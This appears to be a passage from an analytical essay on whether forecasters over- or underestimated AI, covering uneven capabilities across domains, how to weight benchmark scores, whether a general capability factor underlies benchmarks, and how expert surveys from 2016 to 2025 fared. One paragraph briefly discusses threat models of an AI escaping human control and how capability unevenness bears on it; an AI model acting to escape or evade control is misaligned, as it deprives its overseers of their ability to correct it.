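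Suppose a job has three tasks. AI succeeds at two of them 99% of the time and at the other 30% of the time, while a person succeeds at each 90% of the time. If failures are independent, AI completes the whole job 29% of the time and the person 73%. If the person does only the task AI is bad at and AI does the other two, they succeed 88% of the time. Coey uses a model like this to argue that AI's weaknesses matter much less when a job is easy to split up. When it isn't, either the person or AI has to do the whole job. Here the person is the better choice, so AI's higher success rate on two of the tasks goes unused.

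The order of a job's steps can matter too. Suppose AI can do three of five steps. The work changes hands once if those are the first three, but four times if they are the first, third and fifth. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that, because handing work over is costly, the share of steps that AI can do may be a misleading guide to its effect on a job. No set of weights on separate abilities would capture this effect, because it depends on which steps are next to each other.

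Between a simple average and a weakest-link test lies a range of other formulas. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a family of them, called generalised means, to AI's scores in different domains:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The lower p is, the less a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Suppose someone forecast that AI would score 60 in each of four domains, but it scored 90 in three and 10 in the fourth.

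| Way of combining the scores | Forecast | Actual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 60 | 90 | Underestimated |
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 60 | 70 | Underestimated |
| Geometric mean (p approaching 0) | 60 | 52 | Overestimated |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 60 | 30 | Overestimated |
| Lowest score | 60 | 10 | Overestimated |

Every row gives the four domains equal weight, so equal weighting alone doesn't determine the verdict. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* suggests averaging the results over a range of values of p, which makes the verdict depend less on any single value, though someone still has to choose the range.

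Even if the weakest ability matters most, the most overestimated ability may not. Consider a job that requires all five tasks in the earlier example. The forecaster expected AI to master the last of them, theorem proving, after 30 years. The last was actually laundry, which AI mastered after 14. AI could therefore do the job 16 years earlier than forecast, even though it was seven years late at laundry. But if the question is when AI would master *any* of the five, the forecaster overestimated it, expecting it to master the video game after one year when it took five.

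Misuse may depend on the strongest ability instead. A criminal breaking into a bank's computers might need AI only to find a flaw in the software. Because models can have such exceptional abilities, Morris and colleagues warn against tracking only a model's general level of ability, which they call its floor. They say the leading developers use their safety frameworks to look for exceptional abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons.

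However, Morris and colleagues think that complex attacks rarely depend on one narrow skill. Planning such an attack takes reasoning and knowledge of the field as well as a skill such as coding. A skilled attacker can supply what the model lacks, as the person does in the three-task job, but an AI acting alone must have every ability the attack requires. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control, because it depends on people to fill its gaps. They recommend watching both the spikes and the floor, partly because a rising floor makes new spikes more likely.

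Coey says optimists tend to judge AI by its best results and pessimists by its worst. Which standard is appropriate depends on the use. One correct proof settles a mathematical question, however many attempts failed, whereas one conversation in which a chatbot triggers psychosis can do terrible harm. Driving depends on both the best and the worst results, since it requires superhuman perception and the avoidance of mistakes that no person would make. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether the world overestimated it. Coey notes that a pessimist could also argue that even the things AI does best won't have much impact.

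A purpose settles a narrower question than the original one. Whether people underestimated how soon AI could do a housekeeper's job can have a definite answer, as can the same question about a mathematician's job. Neither answer is the overall verdict, unless there is some reason to prefer one purpose to the other. (If a single general ability lay behind performance in every domain, it might provide weights that don't depend on a purpose, which is the subject of the next section.)

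### Price indices and school grades

One might object that people often average unlike things. A consumer price index combines the prices of bread, rent and haircuts, and a school average combines grades in mathematics and French. If those averages make sense, an average forecast error should too.

These averages work because someone has stated the weights. Statistical offices base the weights in a price index on how much households spend on each item, since the aim is to measure changes in the cost of what people buy. Suppose the price of bread rises by 10% and the price of phones falls by 10%. A household that spends 80% on bread and 20% on phones faces inflation of 6%, while one that spends the reverse sees prices fall by 6%. Neither figure is the rate of inflation for everybody, but anyone who knows the weights can tell what each one measures. A school can also fix its weights before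 the exams, so that nobody can choose them to favour a particular pupil.

AI researchers also average unlike things. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that several well-known test collections rank models by a simple average, although critics complain that a few extreme scores can dominate it and that a point on one test may not be equivalent to a point on another. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports such an average well, stating that every benchmark counts equally and warning that the ranking depends heavily on which datasets are included.

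Someone could publish an index of forecast errors in the same way, with the tasks, scale and weights chosen before the results were known. In the five-task example, it would be true both that AI beat the forecast by an average of three years across all five tasks, weighted equally, and that it fell short by an average of 1.25 years across four of them. The objection therefore shows that such averages are meaningful, but not that the question has an answer before someone chooses the weights.

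People who say that the world underestimated or overestimated AI rarely state any weights, so a listener can't tell whether different weights would have reversed the verdict. Reporting the range of weights for which the verdict holds would be more informative. In the example, the verdict that the forecaster underestimated AI holds as long as every task has a weight of more than 14%.

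## Whether one general capability lies behind the profile

Someone with five slightly faulty thermometers can tell whether a day is much warmer than forecast without working out how to weight them, because all five respond to the same thing. If benchmarks are like thermometers, the fourth premise is doubtful. Models that are better at one thing would be better at nearly everything, so there would be a real overall level of capability for people to overestimate or underestimate. The weight given to each benchmark would then depend on how well it measures that level, not on what someone cares about.

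Psychologists have argued about a similar idea for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, explains why. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of these correlations, which even many critics accept, from *g* as their single cause, such as how fast a brain works. The critics point out that scores would also correlate if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests. For AI, too, it is much easier to establish that *g* summarizes the correlations than that it causes them.

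### How to extract a general factor

The starting point is a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A one-factor model describes the score of model i on task j as

$$x_{ij}=a_j+b_j\,g_i+r_{ij}$$

The score is a task constant aⱼ, plus a task slope bⱼ times the model's general capability, plus a remainder rᵢⱼ. If the average model has a general capability of zero, the constant is the average score on the task. The slope is how much the score rises when general capability rises by one unit. The remainder is everything else, such as one model's particular strength in code.

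Nobody can observe g directly, so a computer finds the values that make the remainders as small as possible. One common method, principal component analysis, subtracts each benchmark's average and usually puts the benchmarks on the same scale. It then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and the share of variance it explains is the share of the differences between models that this one number can reproduce.

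If there are k benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of r, that share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\,r}{k}$$

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 between twelve benchmarks, using 96 configurations of recent models (a configuration is a model with a particular reasoning setting). The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. It would explain 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 81% if every pair had a correlation of 0.79. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40% to 60%.

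### One number for each model

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found much the same in 77 older language models (*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, 2024). The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues could use a few such components to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks, using data only from weaker models.

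The best-known single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Multiplying out the bracket gives αC − αD, so −αD corresponds to the task constant. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. GPT-4's estimated capability of 1.60 then implies a score of 83% on that test, and GPT-5's 2.65 implies 93%.

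The method doesn't require every model to have taken every test, because overlaps between benchmarks link them together. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. They acknowledged that a single number can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities and said they chose one for simplicity. Some of the errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a benchmark that used images, and Google's Gemini models tending to do the reverse.

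In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component of a principal component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 explains only about half the variance. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score higher on it if they do well at office work and computer use, and lower if they do well at video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

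AI models' rankings on similar benchmarks are only slightly more correlated than their rankings on dissimilar ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's mathematics score therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

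### One factor, two or several?

Most of the 2026 studies also found a dominant factor, though they disagree about whether one factor is enough. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors did best, explaining more than 90% of the variation on benchmarks that the models had in common. They could predict a model's other scores from its scores on five benchmarks, with a median error of about four points.

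A second or third summary number for a model's capabilities usually adds less information than the first. Zhu predicted models' scores on benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of those other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how more than 4,000 open models answered individual benchmark questions. They concluded that there is a strong general factor but that it can't explain the data alone, and they preferred a statistical model that adds a separate factor for each benchmark. Some training choices moved these separate factors in opposite directions. Models set up for chat were better at following instructions than their general level would suggest, but worse at MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories.

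Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. Among 4,395 models, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation that 19 kinds of puzzle shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. When Kearns allowed for size and for the S-shaped relation between ability and scores, the single factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%.

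But size doesn't seem to have caused the split. A version of the analysis with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. And if larger models are better at nearly everything, size helps explain why there is an overall level and isn't evidence against one.

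Improvement over time is a more serious complication. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer models likewise do better on almost every test, so their scores can correlate across tests even if the improvements are unrelated. Release date accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, and 77% after removing each benchmark's trend over time. Improvement over time therefore inflates the factor but doesn't account for all of it.

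Krakauer also thinks the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. Zhu's much larger set of scores, from July 2026, still had one dominant factor, so a general split into separate factors is unlikely so far.

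All these studies use benchmarks that developers know about. Epoch AI suggested checking whether the factor also predicts performance on something unusual that models haven't trained on. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, comes close to doing this. In the test, models continue sequences, such as the Mediterranean countries in clockwise order from Italy. A program calculates each item's difficulty in advance from how much information a small language model needs, and how long it has to run, to produce the right continuation. Across twelve models, ability on the test correlated at 0.76 with Epoch's index. With so few models, the true figure could easily be 0.4 or 0.9, but a correlation of zero is unlikely.

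### Three models with the same gap

Suppose three models have these scores, in human standard deviations above or below the average person:

| | Mathematics | Vision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Model B | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Model C | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains 100% of the variance. The models' general capabilities are −1, 0 and 1, both slopes are 1, and there are no remainders. Yet all three models are much better than most people at mathematics and much worse than most people at vision, and each has a jaggedness index of 2.

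The gap comes from the task constants, which are 2 for mathematics and −2 for vision. If every vision score were four points higher, all three models would be perfectly even, but the correlation would still be 1, because calculating it begins by subtracting each task's average. Jaggedness is about how models compare with people, and the general factor only describes how they differ from one another, so a large general factor is not evidence against the first premise.

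The constants these methods discard can be large. Hardy and colleagues found that 43% of the variance in raw scores on six benchmarks came from differences between the benchmarks. Some benchmarks are harder for people too, so one would need human scores to tell how much of that variance reflects jaggedness.

Slopes also affect how uneven models are. If the vision slope were 0.5, the vision scores would be −2.5, −2 and −1.5. The correlation would still be perfect, but the gap would widen from 3.5 for the weakest model to 4.5 for the strongest. Progress in general capability can therefore make models more jagged. A possible example is Wu and colleagues' finding that newer models improved much more slowly at matching people's everyday judgments than at mathematics and coding.

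Epoch's scale can't compare models with people using a single number, though one number may be enough to compare models with each other. If every slope is positive, the equation implies that whoever has the higher capability does better on every benchmark. But most people easily beat GPT-5.5 on the ActiveVision puzzles and would lose badly to it on graduate-level science questions, so their capability would have to be both higher and lower than the model's.

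Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering don't solve this problem, because Epoch scales each of them to the same level as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as one would expect of a model that scores 160 overall. A typical model could therefore have the same score on both indices even if all models were superhuman at mathematics and hopeless at software engineering.

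### What a general factor does to forecasts

The factor does give a clear meaning to the common error, the part of a forecast error that all domains share. Suppose a forecaster gets the slopes right but may be wrong about general capability and the task constants. If hats mark the forecast values, the error in domain j is

$$e_j=b_j\,(g-\hat g)+(a_j-\hat a_j)+r_j$$

If general capability rises faster than expected, the first term is positive in every domain with a positive slope. Capabilities in those domains then tend to arrive earlier than forecast, by a wider margin where the slope is steeper. The second term can be positive or negative, and it includes the error from assuming that machines find the same things hard as people do.

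Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. A forecaster who had expected 0.4 units a year, and who thought two milestones lay 1.1 and 2.2 units beyond the best current model, would expect models to reach them in 2.75 and 5.5 years. At the faster pace, models would reach them in two and four years, sooner than forecast. But if the second milestone turned out to be 3.3 units away, reaching it would take six years, half a year longer than forecast. The forecaster would then have underestimated the growth of general capability but overestimated AI's progress on that task.

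The common error is large in practice only if surprises in one domain come with surprises in others. Forecasters may already expect all scores to rise over time, so Krakauer's correlations after removing the time trend are more relevant. All ten were positive, with an average of 0.71, so a model that was ahead of the trend on one benchmark was usually ahead on the rest. But much of the correlation could come from large and small models being released at about the same time. It doesn't show that when the best models improve unexpectedly fast, they do so in every domain.

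Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

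Forecasts would differ between the two worlds. In the deep world, an unexpected advance in training models to write proofs should bring forward many other abilities. In the contingent world, it would bring forward only proofs, unless developers happened to make similar advances elsewhere. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data for particular industries, although they might spend this money even if the training generalised well.

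That example is from 2025. In November 2026, as Williams reported, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. This also leaves open whether one general capability lies behind the profile, since Anthropic could have made Claude capable of this by improving it generally or by working on its mathematics directly.

### Which tasks are in the table

A general factor can only summarise the tasks that researchers include. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used and not yet saturated, and it calculates a model's index for a domain only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks there. These criteria are sensible, because if every model scores zero on a test, researchers cannot use it to compare the models or estimate the test's slope. But the criteria also mean that the data come mostly from tasks that some models can already partly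 do.

The benchmarks behind Epoch's index mostly leave out robotics. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), they cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Memo, the robot that folds laundry, and the language models in the index aren't tested on the same tasks. The high correlations therefore don't show whether a faster rise in general capability would bring household robots any sooner.

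Unlike Spearman's subjects, AI models are also designed by people who know the tests in advance. Developers train for those tests, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and this can raise many scores together without a matching rise in the abilities behind them.

The choice of tasks also limits how useful the factor is for the fourth premise. The factor's weights depend on how many tests each domain has, even though they come from the data and so look less arbitrary than weights based on somebody's interests. Suppose benchmarks have correlations of 0.8 within a domain and 0.5 between domains. The first component then gives coding 85% of the total weight in a set of eight coding tests and two vision tests, but only 15% in a set of two coding tests and eight vision tests. Psychologists needed decades to assemble a set of tests broad enough to represent human intelligence, as the *ADELE technical blog*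 points out, and AI may need a different set.

The objection still succeeds in part. It is possible to determine whether general capability, as measured by a stated set of benchmarks, rose faster than someone forecast, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the person asking cares more about mathematics or housework. But judging whether AI as a whole was overestimated or underestimated would require showing that these are the right benchmarks, which means deciding how much mathematics and how much housework they should include.

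## What past forecasts show when sorted by domain

In 2016, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. The survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), is a good test of the third premise, that forecasts are too early in some domains and too late in others. It covers both mathematics and housework, and 28 of its 32 median dates fall in 2026 or earlier.

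### How the 2016 forecasts looked in 2023

The writer Scott Alexander scored the survey in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. For each milestone, he compared what had happened with the year by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of reaching it. Six milestones came earlier than forecast and six later, including some that AI still hadn't reached. Alexander concluded that the researchers had been "just right" overall.

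His table does contain six upward surprises, but the number of downward ones depends on what counts as late. By 2023, five milestones were overdue, and AI had reached three more between six months and a year after the forecast date. That makes either five or eight. Sorted by domain, the milestones look like this:

| Domain | Early | On time | Up to a year late | Overdue in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
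| Language and knowledge | Open-ended factual questions; questions with no definite answer | History essay | Simple factual questions | Telephone banking |
| Code | Simple Python algorithms | | Sorting very long lists | |
| Speech and vision | Transcribing speech; 3D model from a video | | Grouping unfamiliar objects | |
| Games | Explaining an AI's moves | Poker | | StarCraft; Angry Birds; Atari after 20 minutes' practice |
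| Robotics | | | | Folding laundry |

Milestones in games and robotics tended to arrive later than forecast, while those in the other domains tended to arrive earlier or were mixed. Explaining a move in a game is arguably a language task, and if it is counted in the first row instead, no milestone in the games row came early. The pattern roughly fits the third premise, although the robotics result is based on a single milestone.

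Two of the early results are doubtful. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists speech transcription and the 3D model as reached, but his table for a later survey with the same questions lists both as unreached. If both are excluded, only four milestones came early, and all four involve language or code.

A bigger problem is that forecast dates explain the split at least as well as domains do. All six upward surprises had a median date of 2026. In 2023, a milestone with that date could be early or undecided, but it couldn't be late. None of the eleven milestones that researchers expected by 2023 came early. So the table might show only that researchers were too optimistic about the next few years and too pessimistic about the years after, whatever the domain. They also gave little sign of which domains they expected to come first, since 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away.

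### The same milestones in December 2026

Three years later, we can judge some of the remaining forecasts. AI still missed the forecast dates for the five overdue milestones, even if it has reached them since, but it has reached some of the distant ones much earlier than forecast.

In 2016, the median researcher expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, which was about 40 years too late. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems that were solved within a few months, either by AI alone or by people who relied heavily on it. After OpenAI announced a large batch of solutions on 6 October, the blog Proofs and Prompts published mathematicians' reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens had thought of one of the results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned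 to find a trick from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

Researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, in 2051. As djbinder recounts, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent for school pupils. It would be odd if systems that settle research problems couldn't match the best undergraduates, although a model's skill at one task is often a poor guide to its skill at another. If they could do so by 2026, the forecast was at least 25 years too late.

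In 2016, researchers also expected that by 2026 AI would need less than ten minutes to reach a beginner's level at a randomly chosen game. The closest test is ARC-AGI-3, where the best score reached 100% in November. The forecast looks about right, although ARC-AGI-3 is only a rough test of it because its game-like puzzles are purpose-built and not a random sample of games.

Forecasts of physical milestones have done worse. Researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by the middle of 2021. The robot Memo folds reliably, but it takes over two minutes per garment, so this forecast is off by more than five years. Researchers also expected robots to assemble any Lego set by 2026. A robot that placed each brick as reliably as Memo folds each garment (99.1% of the time) would complete a 500-piece set without an error about 1% of the time. It could correct some of its mistakes,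 but household robots often fail at steps that require precision, and almost every step in assembling a Lego set requires it.

They also expected a robot to beat the best humans over five kilometres by 2026. Tiangong Ultra's 100-metre sprint doesn't show whether a robot can do this, because the best runners take nearly 13 minutes to run five kilometres, and a robot's battery and joints have to last that long.

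| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | By December 2026 | Error on the 2016 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Reached | About +40 years |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly reached | +25 years or more |
| Unfamiliar game in ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | Probably reached | About zero |
| 5K race | 2026 | 2032 | Unclear | Zero or slightly negative |
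| Any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Probably not reached | Slightly negative so far |
| Folding laundry | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not at the best human speed | Below −5 years |

The 2016 survey therefore contains surprises in both directions, and the most extreme ones no longer depend on when anyone scores them. It resembles the invented example with five tasks, in which theorem proving came very early and laundry late. If an index contained only those two milestones and robots mastered laundry today, laundry would need more than 88% of the weight for the average error to be negative. The threshold would be 71% if the index compared waits as ratios, since theorem proving took a fifth of the time that researchers expected and laundry would have taken about twice as long. Most people wouldn't give laundry that much weight, though someone who cares only about housework might.

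### Late, or not attempted?

Some of the downward surprises may not show what AI could do, because Grace's surveys ask when a task will be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year by choosing to, whether or not it would.

By that standard, the Angry Birds forecast may not have failed, even though AI hasn't beaten the human record. In 2016, researchers were 90% sure that AI would win at the game by 2023, and this is the only milestone that fell outside their 90% range. But a leading laboratory has little reason to spend a year on the game, and a well-funded attempt in 2020 might have succeeded.

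This excuse doesn't apply to laundry, because companies have been trying hard to build robots that can do it, and a working one would be worth a lot of money. So laundry is a much better example of a downward surprise than the games, even though the table has more entries for games.

The definition has the opposite effect on upward surprises. If AI proved a theorem in 2026, doing so was feasible by then and perhaps earlier, so measuring from the date of the proof can only understate how early it became feasible.

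### Researchers put mathematics last

Grace repeated the survey in 2022, asking mostly different researchers the same questions. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than the new median forecasts and none came on time or later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range.

In 2023, no milestone in the 2022 survey could yet be late, because the earliest median date was 2024, for Angry Birds. The absence of late milestones is therefore not evidence that the experts' judgement had become much worse or that AI had suddenly sped up everywhere.

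The forecasts for the nine milestones reached early were real mistakes, but of more than one kind. AI had reached three of the milestones before the survey began, so those errors came from not knowing what AI could already do rather than from failing to predict progress. For example, the program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. ChatGPT reached another five milestones three months after the survey closed, when researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

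Alexander also compared the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones with the actual order, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2. The correlation would be about this low if forecasters knew little about which domains would come first. However, half of the 32 median forecasts were for the same year, 2027, so there was hardly any expected order to test.

Alexander thinks researchers pick a length of time that sounds reasonable. Easy-sounding tasks get a few years, medium-sounding ones five to ten, and hard-sounding ones about fifty, regardless of when someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between staying the same and moving the full six years that fixed lengths of time would imply. If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts were accurate partly by luck, because AI happened to master the medium-sounding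 tasks when researchers had said it would.

"Hard-sounding" presumably means hard-sounding to a person, so this account is relevant to the second premise, that forecasters rely on how hard tasks are for people. The 2023 survey, in which Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks, gives better evidence. The researchers expected research mathematics to take AI the longest. They predicted that AI would be able to wire a new home in 17 years, prove publishable theorems in 22, and solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in 27. AI did both of the mathematical tasks within about three years.

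The researchers also named jobs they thought would be among the last for machines to take over. The most popular category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, health professionals, management and the arts. No category of manual work made the top five. Most of these specialists have presumably heard of Moravec's paradox, the observation that perception and movement are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning, but their ranking largely goes against it.

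The forecasts didn't always rank tasks by how hard they are for people. In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat the best StarCraft and poker players within about four years, although very few people can play at that level. They may have been extrapolating from AI's recent victory at Go. Experts also had another reason to doubt AI's mathematical ability in 2023, because the language models of the time couldn't reliably multiply large numbers. So the survey shows that experts expected AI's progress in mathematics to come later than it did, but only suggests that they did so because mathematics is hard for people.

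The date barely changed in the next round, the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts presents in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, still almost thirty years away, as it had been a year earlier.

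Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got a forecast of 17 years to human-level AI when they gave people probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years when they gave people years and asked for probabilities. An error of a year or two on a survey milestone therefore means little. The error on mathematics is too large for the wording to matter, since even halving the 27-year forecast would have put the first solution in 2037.

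### A panel with probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, with superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

The error in this forecast is harder to measure. The panel gave the event a 60% chance and it happened, so in one sense the forecast was right, but the panel apparently didn't expect it so soon. If the median expert thought the solution was equally likely to come in each year that the problem remained open, 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about 6% by the end of 2026.

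The experts also disagreed widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. On the same assumption, those figures imply about 10% and 2% for the first year. Even the optimistic experts would have been surprised, so it is fair to say that the panel underestimated AI's progress in mathematics despite the disagreement.

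LEAP's forecasts for FrontierMath are easier to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the experts' median forecast of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

A few people predicted this kind of progress in mathematics, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in July 2025. Todd recalls that the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

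### Five benchmarks in 2025

People keep arguing about whether AI has really reached milestones like these. One-year forecasts of benchmark scores avoid most of that dispute, and they can be checked on a known date and found too high or too low.

The website AI Digest collected such forecasts for 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) covers 421 people who responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for five benchmarks with the best scores at the end of the year.

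| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |

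(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a model starts with and 1 is the score of human experts.)

Across the four percentage scores, the common error is about +6.6 points and the standard deviation of the domain errors is about 10.5, a ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, the bell-curve formula predicts that 27% of errors will be negative, and here one in four was. The estimate is fragile because it uses only four benchmarks. OSWorld's score was 66.3% when Epoch AI first published its results, and it rose to 72.6% in a later correction.

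Many of the reasons respondents gave have nothing to do with how hard the tasks are for people. Some expected low Cybench scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high ones, which might draw attention to their models' ability to hack. These respondents were predicting what companies would publish, and if they had been right, the published score would have made AI look less capable than it was.

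On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suit code and that companies train hard for this test. Both arguments were reasonable, and Epoch AI found it puzzling that the score didn't get closer to 90%. One possible explanation is that the forecast was about right for the models' combined results but too high for any single model. In Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, almost exactly the forecast, but no model solved all of those in one run.

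This downward surprise came in software, where AI is strong. AI can therefore fall short of forecasts in a domain without being weak in it, because forecasters who know that AI is good at something can expect too much of it.

AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were still too low or about right on four of five benchmarks, even though a group this optimistic would be expected to overestimate AI if anyone did. They also predicted roughly half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, though that forecast was about customer demand rather than capabilities. Outside software, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Respondents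 had doubted that models could give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

The timing helped respondents a little. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered afterwards had a much smaller rise to predict.

### The same AI, seen by different forecasters

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and those of others. He had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score had reached 94% by September, so his forecast was at least 62 points too low. The AI Digest respondents were off by less than one point on the same benchmark, but they were forecasting only a year ahead and didn't have to predict 2026.

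AI also exceeded the forecast in programming. Todd forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, would be 23% at the end of 2026. It was already 53% at the end of 2025.

Todd's forecast for long software tasks did better. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this "time horizon" to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which seemed on track in October.

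Two mistakes explain most of Todd's errors, and neither is specific to one domain. One was misjudging how fast AI would improve. Progress sped up around 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so this misjudgment made every forecast too low.

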